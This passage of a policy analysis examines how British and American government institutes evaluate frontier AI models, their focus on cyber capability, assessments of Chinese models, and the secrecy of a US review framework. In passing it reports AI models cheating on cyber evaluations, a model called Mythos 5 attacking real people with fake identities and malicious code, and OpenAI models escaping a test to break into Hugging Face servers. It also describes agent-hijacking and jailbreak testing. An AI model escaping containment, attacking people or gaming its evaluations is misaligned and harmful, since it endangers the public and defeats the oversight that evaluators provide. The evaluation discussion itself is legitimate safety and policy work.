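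Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle this kind of work, which he called a "huge national security issue". The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause could have erased most of any American lead in this field.

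Restrictions could also reduce the outside checking that makes encryption trustworthy. Under the proposed rules, researchers might need clearances for work like the July discovery of a weakness in the HAWK signature scheme. The rules might even bar some non-U.S. cryptographers from seeing their own results, according to Reuters' other source.

The companies themselves had told the government about their progress, so the pause, like the export order in June, gives developers a reason to be careful about what they report. The NSA could end up with worse information, even if its testers are skilled.

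### Who has to believe the results

People outside government have the least evidence to go on. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). About half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the US military and in university researchers, and slightly fewer had that much in technology companies, non-profits and American intelligence organisations.

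That gives little support to the idea that Americans generally reject intelligence agencies' involvement in AI. But the question was about developing AI, not testing it, and the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release. Researchers could isolate the effect of an intelligence agency's involvement by showing everyone the same test report, telling a random half that the NSA produced it and the other half that a civilian agency did, and comparing how many in each group believe it. With 2,000 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points.

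Developers know more about their own models than the public does, so they can often tell whether a result is plausible. They also have to trust the government with what they hand over. The Council on Foreign Relations says that if the government breaks the limits on use in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, OpenAI can enforce them only by ending the contract. A developer could similarly stop giving the NSA new models, but it could not take back what the agency had already learned. Budd's letter praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise but said it was the civilian testers at NIST whom leading AI companies had come to trust. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to let CAISI publish where possible.

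Security researchers usually want evidence they can check. In June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift its restriction on Anthropic's models. They said it had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The NSA had not ordered that restriction, and some of the signatories depended on the models for their business. Still, the letter suggests how they might react if the NSA recommended a similar restriction based on a secret test.

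Close allies are in a better position, because the NSA can show them classified evidence. The NSA already issues security advice with some of them. In December 2025, for example, it issued guidance with Australia's cyber agency on using AI safely in industrial control systems. Neither such advice nor the Five Eyes warning in June shows that allies would accept the NSA's test results. Germany might be more cautious than Australia, since documents from the Snowden leak indicated that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

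Rival governments have the most reason to suspect deception. China would be unlikely to believe the NSA if it said that an American model was harmless or that a Chinese one was dangerous. China might learn more from what the agency did. If the NSA suddenly told American organisations to replace a type of encryption, a rival could infer that American models had found a weakness in it and start looking for the same one.

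## Do security priorities decide what is measured?

An evaluator can report every result honestly and still give a lopsided picture, because it chooses which subjects, skills and models to test and the threshold at which a score becomes a concern. Security priorities have clearly influenced which subjects the British and American institutes study and which models the American one publishes results for. Both institutes also publish more about attack than defence, but security priorities may not be the reason. No public evidence so far shows that the US threshold has changed how developers build their models.

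### What changed when "safety" left the names

When Britain's institute launched in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. By early 2025, according to The Independent, its remit covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures worked.

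In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other programmes in the ministry would deal with them, including one that supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He kept loss of control among the institute's concerns, warning in the letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

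The government played down the change. Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change" and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the government institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, seeing it as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what models can do, which is different from using them.

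The loss-of-control work continued. In 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in its cyber evaluations, and it investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Both projects went beyond measuring hacking ability to study how models behave. It is harder to tell how much research on bias the renaming ended, because the tests promised at launch may never have been run.

The American institute was originally meant to understand and define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). When it became CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The department also gave it tasks more related to national rivalry, such as assessing the state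 of international AI competition and helping to ensure "US dominance" of AI standards.

| Subject | UK AISI from February 2025 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named as a focus | Named as a focus |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named as a focus | Named as a focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Named as a focus | Not named |
| Bias and free speech | Excluded | Not named, apart from foreign influence |
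| Dangers from the models themselves | Included | Named only for adversaries' models |
| Foreign models | Told to test models from anywhere | Named as a focus |

Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie was right that testing continued, as CAISI later completed dozens of evaluations, but the new tasks support Carvao's view that the purpose of the testing had changed. The Congressional Research Service also noted "an apparent shift" in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

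CAISI still measured one kind of political slant, as a security risk. In December 2025, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and about 7% in English (CAISI, 2025). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same test but reported no equivalent test for the talking points of the US or any other government. Its 2026 assessments of Chinese models leave the measure out.

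CAISI's published work from 2025 and 2026 also contains nothing like UK AISI's research on loss of control, though CAISI may do such work in private. NIST also has testers outside CAISI. In July 2026 it announced a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models "in select areas", according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

### Attack and defence

The Congressional Research Service interpreted Executive Order 14409 as directing agencies to assess how models might help in offensive and defensive cyber operations. Nearly all the cyber scores the two institutes publish measure how well models can attack.

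One example is ExploitBench, which CAISI describes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The benchmark gives a model a vulnerable copy of V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the vulnerability. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. Each attack can earn up to 16 flags, for steps that range from making the program reach the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of all flags that the model captures across 41 vulnerabilities.

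CAISI also uses a set of 285 hacking puzzles, and both institutes use a cyber range called The Last Ones. None of these tests measures whether a model can repair a flaw or notice an intruder.

CAISI tests how well models resist attack. In an agent hijacking test, the evaluator hides malicious instructions in an email, calendar entry or document and checks whether a model that reads it follows them. CAISI calls this "a key area of focus". The result is useful to a company that wants to give a model access to its email, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could help the company's security team defend a network.

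Attack is easier to score than defence, because a repair might stop one attack but leave a similar one open and break something else in the program. This difficulty cannot fully explain a focus on attack, because CAISI already uses a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in real software and the results are tested. CAISI could adapt ExploitBench to test defence in a similar way by withholding the patch, asking the model to write one, and trying known attacks against the repaired program.

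The imbalance matters because officials use evaluations to decide who should get a model early. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into networks, but one can repair twice as many flaws. Giving that one to hospitals and banks first would do more good, but an attack score would not distinguish the two models. The classified US benchmark may include defensive tests, but the public cannot tell.

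### Why open-weight models fall outside the US framework

The August 2026 framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released".

Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. He called it a way to cooperate with developers before release, and said officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. His point about the framework's reach is sound, since a voluntary American scheme cannot make a Chinese company submit its models.

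But American companies release open-weight models too, and the case for testing them before release is stronger than for closed models. When officials objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for everyone within a day, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that after release the developer also can no longer monitor users, ban them or improve the filters, and that people can often easily remove a model's trained refusals.

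People disagree about who gains from the exemption. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House AI adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Nolan reported that some smaller American developers instead feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to be "government-approved". He also reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Both predictions are plausible, but neither side has shown that the framework has changed which models customers choose.

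The policy may not last. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that on 4 August officials told industry executives they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Leaving a model out of the framework does not stop the government from measuring it. CAISI can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers without the developer's help.

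President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave the first results in September 2025, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on the American models.

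| Assessment | American models compared | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 32% on hacking puzzles; GPT-5.5 scored 71% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21% on ExploitBench; Mythos Preview scored 57% |
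| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | The most cyber-capable American models | Step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones; the American models averaged 28.5 |

In the second assessment, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It reached this figure with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different tests. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results:

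chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics each made up a fifth of the score, so this was more a comparison of general ability than a security test.

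Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that three of the nine benchmarks produced most of the gap. CAISI had run DeepSeek on only a sample of the hacking puzzles in one benchmark and estimated the rest. It had built the second benchmark itself and kept it private, and it scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at three to seven months in a separate index. Brand and Lambert also thought CAISI's simple set-up did not bring out what any of the models could do. They disagreed about what this meant for the closed models' real lead, which Lambert thought was larger than Brand did.

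The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, when its maker, Moonshot AI, was offering the model as a service but had not yet released its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber evaluations. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

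NIST accurately summarised the result as "significantly below" the frontier, but Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A company with a poorly defended network has more reason to care that an open-weight model could take over that network than that a closed American model would do so more reliably.

### Did the assessments serve trade rivalry?

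Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave critics a reason to think that security priorities decide what is measured. When the first DeepSeek report came out, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called the report a "political hit piece" and said that the government was presenting industrial policy as security research. Hartford makes open models with few restrictions, so the subject affects his own work.

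Some of Hartford's objections are good. CAISI counted downloads of DeepSeek's models as evidence of a growing risk, but a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends no data to China, unlike a user of DeepSeek's app. CAISI also used some private benchmarks, so outsiders could not repeat those tests, and it did not test American models for American political bias. His complaint that CAISI left out other open models was only partly right, because the comparison included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, though not Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral.

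Lutnick's argument also treated DeepSeek's low scores as a danger, including its low scores on hacking. Under the 2026 executive order, however, a high hacking score makes an American model a security concern. A model that is bad at hacking is less useful to attackers, whoever made it. The jailbreak and hijacking results supported Lutnick's warning much better than the capability scores did.

Later reports covered subjects that matter more to economic competition than to security. CAISI compared the costs of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and a similar American model, counted downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking, and listed the revenue and market value of GLM-5.2's developer. In June 2026, a letter published by Senator Budd's office praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones, so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

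Defenders can reply that much of the work is open to checking. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run it on ExploitBench, which is public. CAISI described its settings and first reproduced some of the developers' own scores to make sure it had set the models up properly. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it said it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

CAISI also published findings that favoured Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models could have left these out.

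UK AISI's separate tests are even better evidence, because Britain has less interest in American dominance. UK AISI found, as did CAISI, that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. It put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, and said it had probably underestimated these models slightly. The two institutes work closely together, so they may share some blind spots.

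Publishing the numbers also lets readers find discrepancies. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24%. The later document does not explain the change, which could come from different settings. The difference is too small to alter any conclusion, but outsiders could not have asked about it if the assessments had been secret.

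The comparison of safeguards is less convincing. CAISI tested the American models with all their developers' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters the Chinese company may use on its service. This is a fair way to compare what a criminal could download, but a poor guide to which company's service is safer.

The numbers therefore look largely sound, and the clearest sign of political influence is which ones are made public. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out the month after the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, while most of its results on American models stayed private. Its recent publications cover the flaws of Chinese models much more than those of American ones.

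### What a single threshold could do

The Congressional Research Service warned that the executive order could leave gaps in coverage if its criteria were too narrow. Read strictly, the criteria would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The August framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, which could close that gap, though CAISI can already test for biological risks separately under its agreements with developers.

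Even within hacking, a single number depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave these scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 was close to Opus 4.8 at building exploits but far ahead of it on the puzzles. A 50% threshold on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview, while a 60% threshold on the puzzles would also cover GPT-5.5. Whoever chooses the test can therefore decide which companies face a review without changing any scores.

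Chance also affects whether a model near the threshold scores above or below it. GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score was 40.7%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If the threshold were 40% and the model's true score were 40.7%, the model would score below the threshold in about a quarter of repeated tests.

A capability score also leaves out price. UK AISI estimated that, at list prices, one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. Repeated attempts could make up for a low success rate, but they would not help with a step that the model cannot do.

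The larger worry is that developers will build their models to suit the threshold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A company that wanted to avoid a 30-day review could train its model to do badly on the kinds of task it expected in the test, while leaving it good at others that attackers could use. A company that wanted the prestige of a covered model could train its model to do well on the expected tasks instead.

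On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its V4 Pro model seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which included private tests, it performed like one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have trained for the tests it reported or picked the ones on which the model did well. Either way, the company was trying to impress customers, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a government threshold.

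For now, companies may not know what the government expects of them. According to Axios, industry representatives who saw the final framework in August could not photograph it, so they have to rely on memory. In September, people involved said it was still unclear how to define a covered frontier model, and one of them summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

Developers could eventually work out a precise threshold even if it were secret, because the order lets them ask whether a model under development qualifies. If a company could score its models on a similar 100-point scale, each well-chosen question would halve the range of possible thresholds, and seven would narrow it to less than one point. Officials have made this harder by asking for models that are nearly ready for release, because a company has only a few of those each year. They could make it harder still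 by changing the tests regularly and using several instead of one.

### The case for a narrow focus

A focus on hacking is defensible even if security priorities are the reason for it. The danger is close, since AISI found that models' hacking ability was improving rapidly even before Mythos Preview. Hacking ability is also easier to measure than most social harms, and testing it draws on knowledge that governments already have.

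It makes sense for CAISI's small staff to focus on security tests, mainly because few others can run them. A university can test a released chatbot for bias through the same service everyone else uses, but it usually cannot get an unreleased model with the safeguards off.

Harms that are easy to measure are not always the most serious, and if a government funds only cyber tests, its best evidence will continue to be about cyber risks. Britain moved responsibility for bias to other programmes, which, as Kyle described them, do not test frontier models before release. If a new model treated some groups much worse than others, the government might not find out until millions of people were using it.

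The July incident also showed that hacking ability is hard to separate from behaviour. A tester interested only in capability could have recorded Mythos 5's fake identities and malicious code as signs of skill. UK AISI could investigate why the model acted this way because the institute had kept researchers who study model behaviour. CAISI's published remit does not include investigating this kind of question in American models.

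## Should the results be secret?

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials wanted a pause while agencies put the executive order into effect, and CAISI could keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

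That concern is a good reason to hide some of an evaluator's findings, such as unfixed flaws. It is a weaker reason to hide a score, and an even weaker one to hide the rules of the testing programme, which the White House decided in August not to publish either.

### What CAISI has published since June

A pause tied to the order might have ended in August, when the agencies finished the framework. On 8 November ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research, which is an overstatement. The publications on NIST's website since June cover three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The center has also issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

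The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives the developer's stock market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have published or revised it more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Either the halt never covered Chinese models or officials made an exception for them.

The administration may have stopped only the reports that might embarrass American companies, but the record also fits two more mundane explanations. Trump's AI Action Plan had specifically directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI also tests unreleased American models under confidentiality agreements, whereas it can download a Chinese open-weight model without one. If CAISI published a report on an American model already on sale, with the developer's consent, that would show that confidentiality had been the main obstacle.

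The halt may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. The detailed reports that CAISI had published since its renaming in 2025 already dealt mainly with Chinese models, and the GLM-5.2 report still included scores for three American models after the halt. NIST was vaguer in the Kimi K3 assessment, where it averaged the best American models' results on The Last Ones and did not name the four publicly released closed models that had completed the range.

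Members of both parties in Congress objected to the halt. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. In the letter, which Budd's office published, he argued that published findings help other researchers and benchmark makers, and that CAISI's work strengthens outside testers as well as the government. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible" and warned about foreign attempts to steal or sabotage American technology.

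Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to explain by 1 September why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed its announcement of testing agreements. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan called for them. Dropping those findings was odd if the administration wanted the reports mainly to use against China.

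### The framework that only some companies have seen

The executive order makes the benchmarking process classified, but it does not classify the voluntary framework or require anyone to publish it. On 3 August a White House official acknowledged to Axios that the framework was not classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess or rely on leaks about the 30-day review and the exemption for open models.

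Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

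Smaller developers had a more practical complaint, which was that they couldn't plan without knowing the rules. If a company knows them, it can schedule its launch around a month of testing and prepare the secure storage that officials want. Otherwise, it may finish a model and then discover that it needs another month. Accounts of who attended the August briefing differ. Forlini's sources mentioned a variety of smaller companies, while a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both could be true if officials held several meetings that day.

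Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that generally opposes regulation, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally favours it. They accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework, but insisted on seeing its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They also argued that Congress needed the text because it was writing its own AI laws. One bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would create a civilian-led system of federal oversight.

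The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best argument against the letter, which is that a published framework would tell sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they don't. The article responds that officials could publish who conducts the review and how long it takes without publishing the contents of the tests. That seems right, because the argument for secrecy applies to some parts of the framework and the coalition was mostly asking for others.

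### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, which can refuse only on certain grounds. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other agencies, and on 1 September it sued them. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group sought the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms for taking part and the legal authority behind the programme. It expressly did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

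The group argued that secret rules prevent the usual checks on government, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify, and an excluded company cannot find out why it was excluded. It also contrasted the government's secrecy with the response to an accident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks, and METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. By contrast, people trying to prevent another such accident cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it. The comparison is fair but inexact, because an account of a past accident gives away less than a description of future tests.

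In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September but the administration still declined to produce key documents. On 30 October Cairncross's office withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the office's list.

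| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

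The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but an official treated the framework as unclassified in August. The framework may have been classified later, or the official may have been careless. The government has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

The listed messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, so officials were clearing organisations to use unreleased models more than a month before they finished the framework for doing so. The only record the government offered on its legal authority was the draft order, which dates from three days after Trump cancelled the May signing. The order may discuss the government's powers, but it cannot create any because it is only a draft.

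Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. If the dispute continues, the judge can read the withheld pages in private before deciding whether the exemptions apply.

### What secrecy protects

As ABC News pointed out, a US agency crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the data. AI testers can't fully copy this because some of a cyber evaluator's findings, unlike crash ratings, could help an attacker. How much they would help depends on what the evaluator publishes.

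| Item | What publication would reveal | Who could misuse it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The exact tasks and answers | Developers who train on them | Whether the tasks measure hacking ability well |
| Discovered flaws | How to break into particular software | Attackers, until users install a fix | Whether the flaws are real and officials reported them promptly |
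| Capability scores | How well a model hacks | Thieves and rival governments, before release | Whether other testers get similar results |
| Threshold | The score that triggers special handling | Developers who want to stay just below it | Whether officials treat companies alike |
| Procedures | Who tests, for how long and under what rules | Thieves, if the rules describe where models are kept | Whether officials follow their own rules |
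| Names of participants | Who submits models and who gets early access | Thieves and competitors | Whether officials favour certain companies |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest how much it could matter if test questions leaked and developers trained on them. The developer placed the model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark of real software bugs, and 19 points behind on a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language. The two benchmarks test different skills, so leaked questions may explain only part of the difference.

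Secrecy is more urgent for an unfixed flaw, but it usually doesn't need to last as long. Once most users have installed the fix, publishing the flaw does little harm and can show when the testers found it and when they told the software's maker. Those dates would be especially valuable if the NSA ran the test.

Hiding scores is much harder to justify once a model is on sale. Criminals can test the model themselves, and UK AISI publishes named results for American models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report even gives scores for three American models with their outer filters switched off, so the government evidently thinks some such scores are safe to publish. Before release, however, thieves could use a high score to identify which company has a model worth stealing. A very specific score could also point to a weakness in the system being attacked. If a model suddenly became good at attacking one type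 of encryption, people who rely on that encryption would need a warning before the result was published.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Developers could train their models around a published pass mark, but the government could use a secret one to hide favouritism. OpenAI and Meta publish their own thresholds in words. The government could do the same by announcing, for example, that a model is covered if it can take over a well-defended network without human help, while keeping the tasks and the pass mark secret.

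The case for hiding the procedures as a whole is weak. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which agency leads a review or how a company can dispute the result. Knowing where officials store models that lack safeguards would help a thief, but officials could redact that information. The law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and Cairncross's office said nothing in the 60 pages qualified. That is hard to believe of the framework, since the published executive order already describes parts of the same process.

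The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because each partner has a model that thieves want. Cairncross's office also said the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. But Anthropic publicly named eleven of its partners for Mythos Preview in April, so secrecy cannot be essential for all of them. Without names, outsiders cannot tell whether early access went to the rural hospitals and local utilities mentioned in the order or to companies with political connections. Officials could ask each partner for permission to name it. If some refused, officials could publish how many of those partners were in each industry and the criteria for choosing them.

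### Between secrecy and publication

Most of these conflicts have a partial solution. Delayed release works well for flaws and old test questions, because the reason for hiding them eventually goes away. The delay needs a definite end, such as 30 days after a fix or the day the evaluator stops using a test. The June halt had no such end, and CAISI had still not resumed regular reports on American models months after the framework was completed.

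An evaluator can also describe its method while hiding the questions. CAISI did this for its private test of whether models refuse malicious hacking requests. It disclosed the number of requests (30), the topics they cover and how it chose the jailbreaks, but not the requests themselves. This lets readers judge how precise the score is, since one different answer out of 30 changes it by more than three percentage points.

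If the questions are secret, an evaluator could swap them after seeing the results. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of the question file before the test, since nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. When the evaluator later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions are the originals. A matching hash would not show that the questions were good, but researchers could judge that once they had the file.

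Summaries reveal less, but they are often too vague to check. Examples include UK AISI's result for 22 unnamed models and the US government's count of the flaws it disclosed in 2023. A summary should at least include the totals readers need to calculate a rate.

When a threshold or an unfixed flaw is kept secret, outsiders with security clearances may be the only available check. They could receive a set of past test results without the companies' names, apply the threshold themselves and compare their decisions with the NSA's. A pattern of disagreement would suggest either favouritism or a badly defined threshold. The value of such a review depends on who picks the reviewers, and the public still has to trust their account. The review would be more credible if they could publish, without the agency's permission, how often they disagreed with it.

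### An imaginary assessment

Suppose a government agency tests an unreleased American model called Kestrel. The model solves 117 of 180 hidden hacking puzzles and takes over a simulated network in 7 of 10 attempts. It also searches 40 widely used programs and finds one unknown flaw in each of 14. By the day Kestrel goes on sale, the programs' makers have fixed nine of the flaws. The agency has decided that Kestrel is a covered frontier model.

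| Finding | Publish on launch day | Publish later |
|---|---|---|
| 117 of 180 puzzles | The score, the types of puzzle and the hash of the puzzle file | The puzzles, once the agency retires them |
| 7 of 10 network attacks | The score and the network's size and defences | The full design, once the agency retires it |
| 14 flaws | The number found and fixed, with details of the nine fixes | Details of the other five, each after its fix |
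| Covered-model decision | The decision and a description of the threshold in words | A cleared reviewer's view of whether the agency applied it consistently |

The launch-day report would also give the model version, test dates, token budget, tools and whether the safeguards were on, so that readers could judge how far to trust each score. Solving 117 puzzles is a success rate of 65%, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, so the network result shows that Kestrel can carry out the attack but not how reliably.

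None of this reveals where the five unfixed flaws are, but details that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. If the agency named all 40 programs, an attacker could set aside the nine with published fixes and would have a 5 in 31 chance, about one in six, of picking a program with one of the remaining flaws. If the agency also reported that those five flaws were all in hospital software, and that only six of the 31 programs were used in hospitals, the attacker's chance would rise to five in six. The agency should therefore keep the list of programs private until the makers have fixed all 14 flaws. It should also have someone who did not write the report check it for combinations like this before publication.

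Published scores could also reveal the threshold. If an earlier model solved 61% of the puzzles and was not covered, while Kestrel solved 65% and was covered, readers could infer that the threshold lies between those scores, assuming the decision depends only on the puzzles. The agency could prevent this by basing the decision partly on a separate test and showing that test's scores only to cleared reviewers.

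On launch day, outsiders could run Kestrel on public benchmarks and ask the nine software makers whether the flaws were real. The safeguards on the version customers use might lower its scores, so scores modestly below the agency's would not prove that the agency had made a mistake. Once the makers had repaired the other five flaws, the agency would publish the dates it found and reported each one. Hospitals would then learn if the agency had known about a flaw in their software for four months before telling the maker.

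## Who should run the evaluations?

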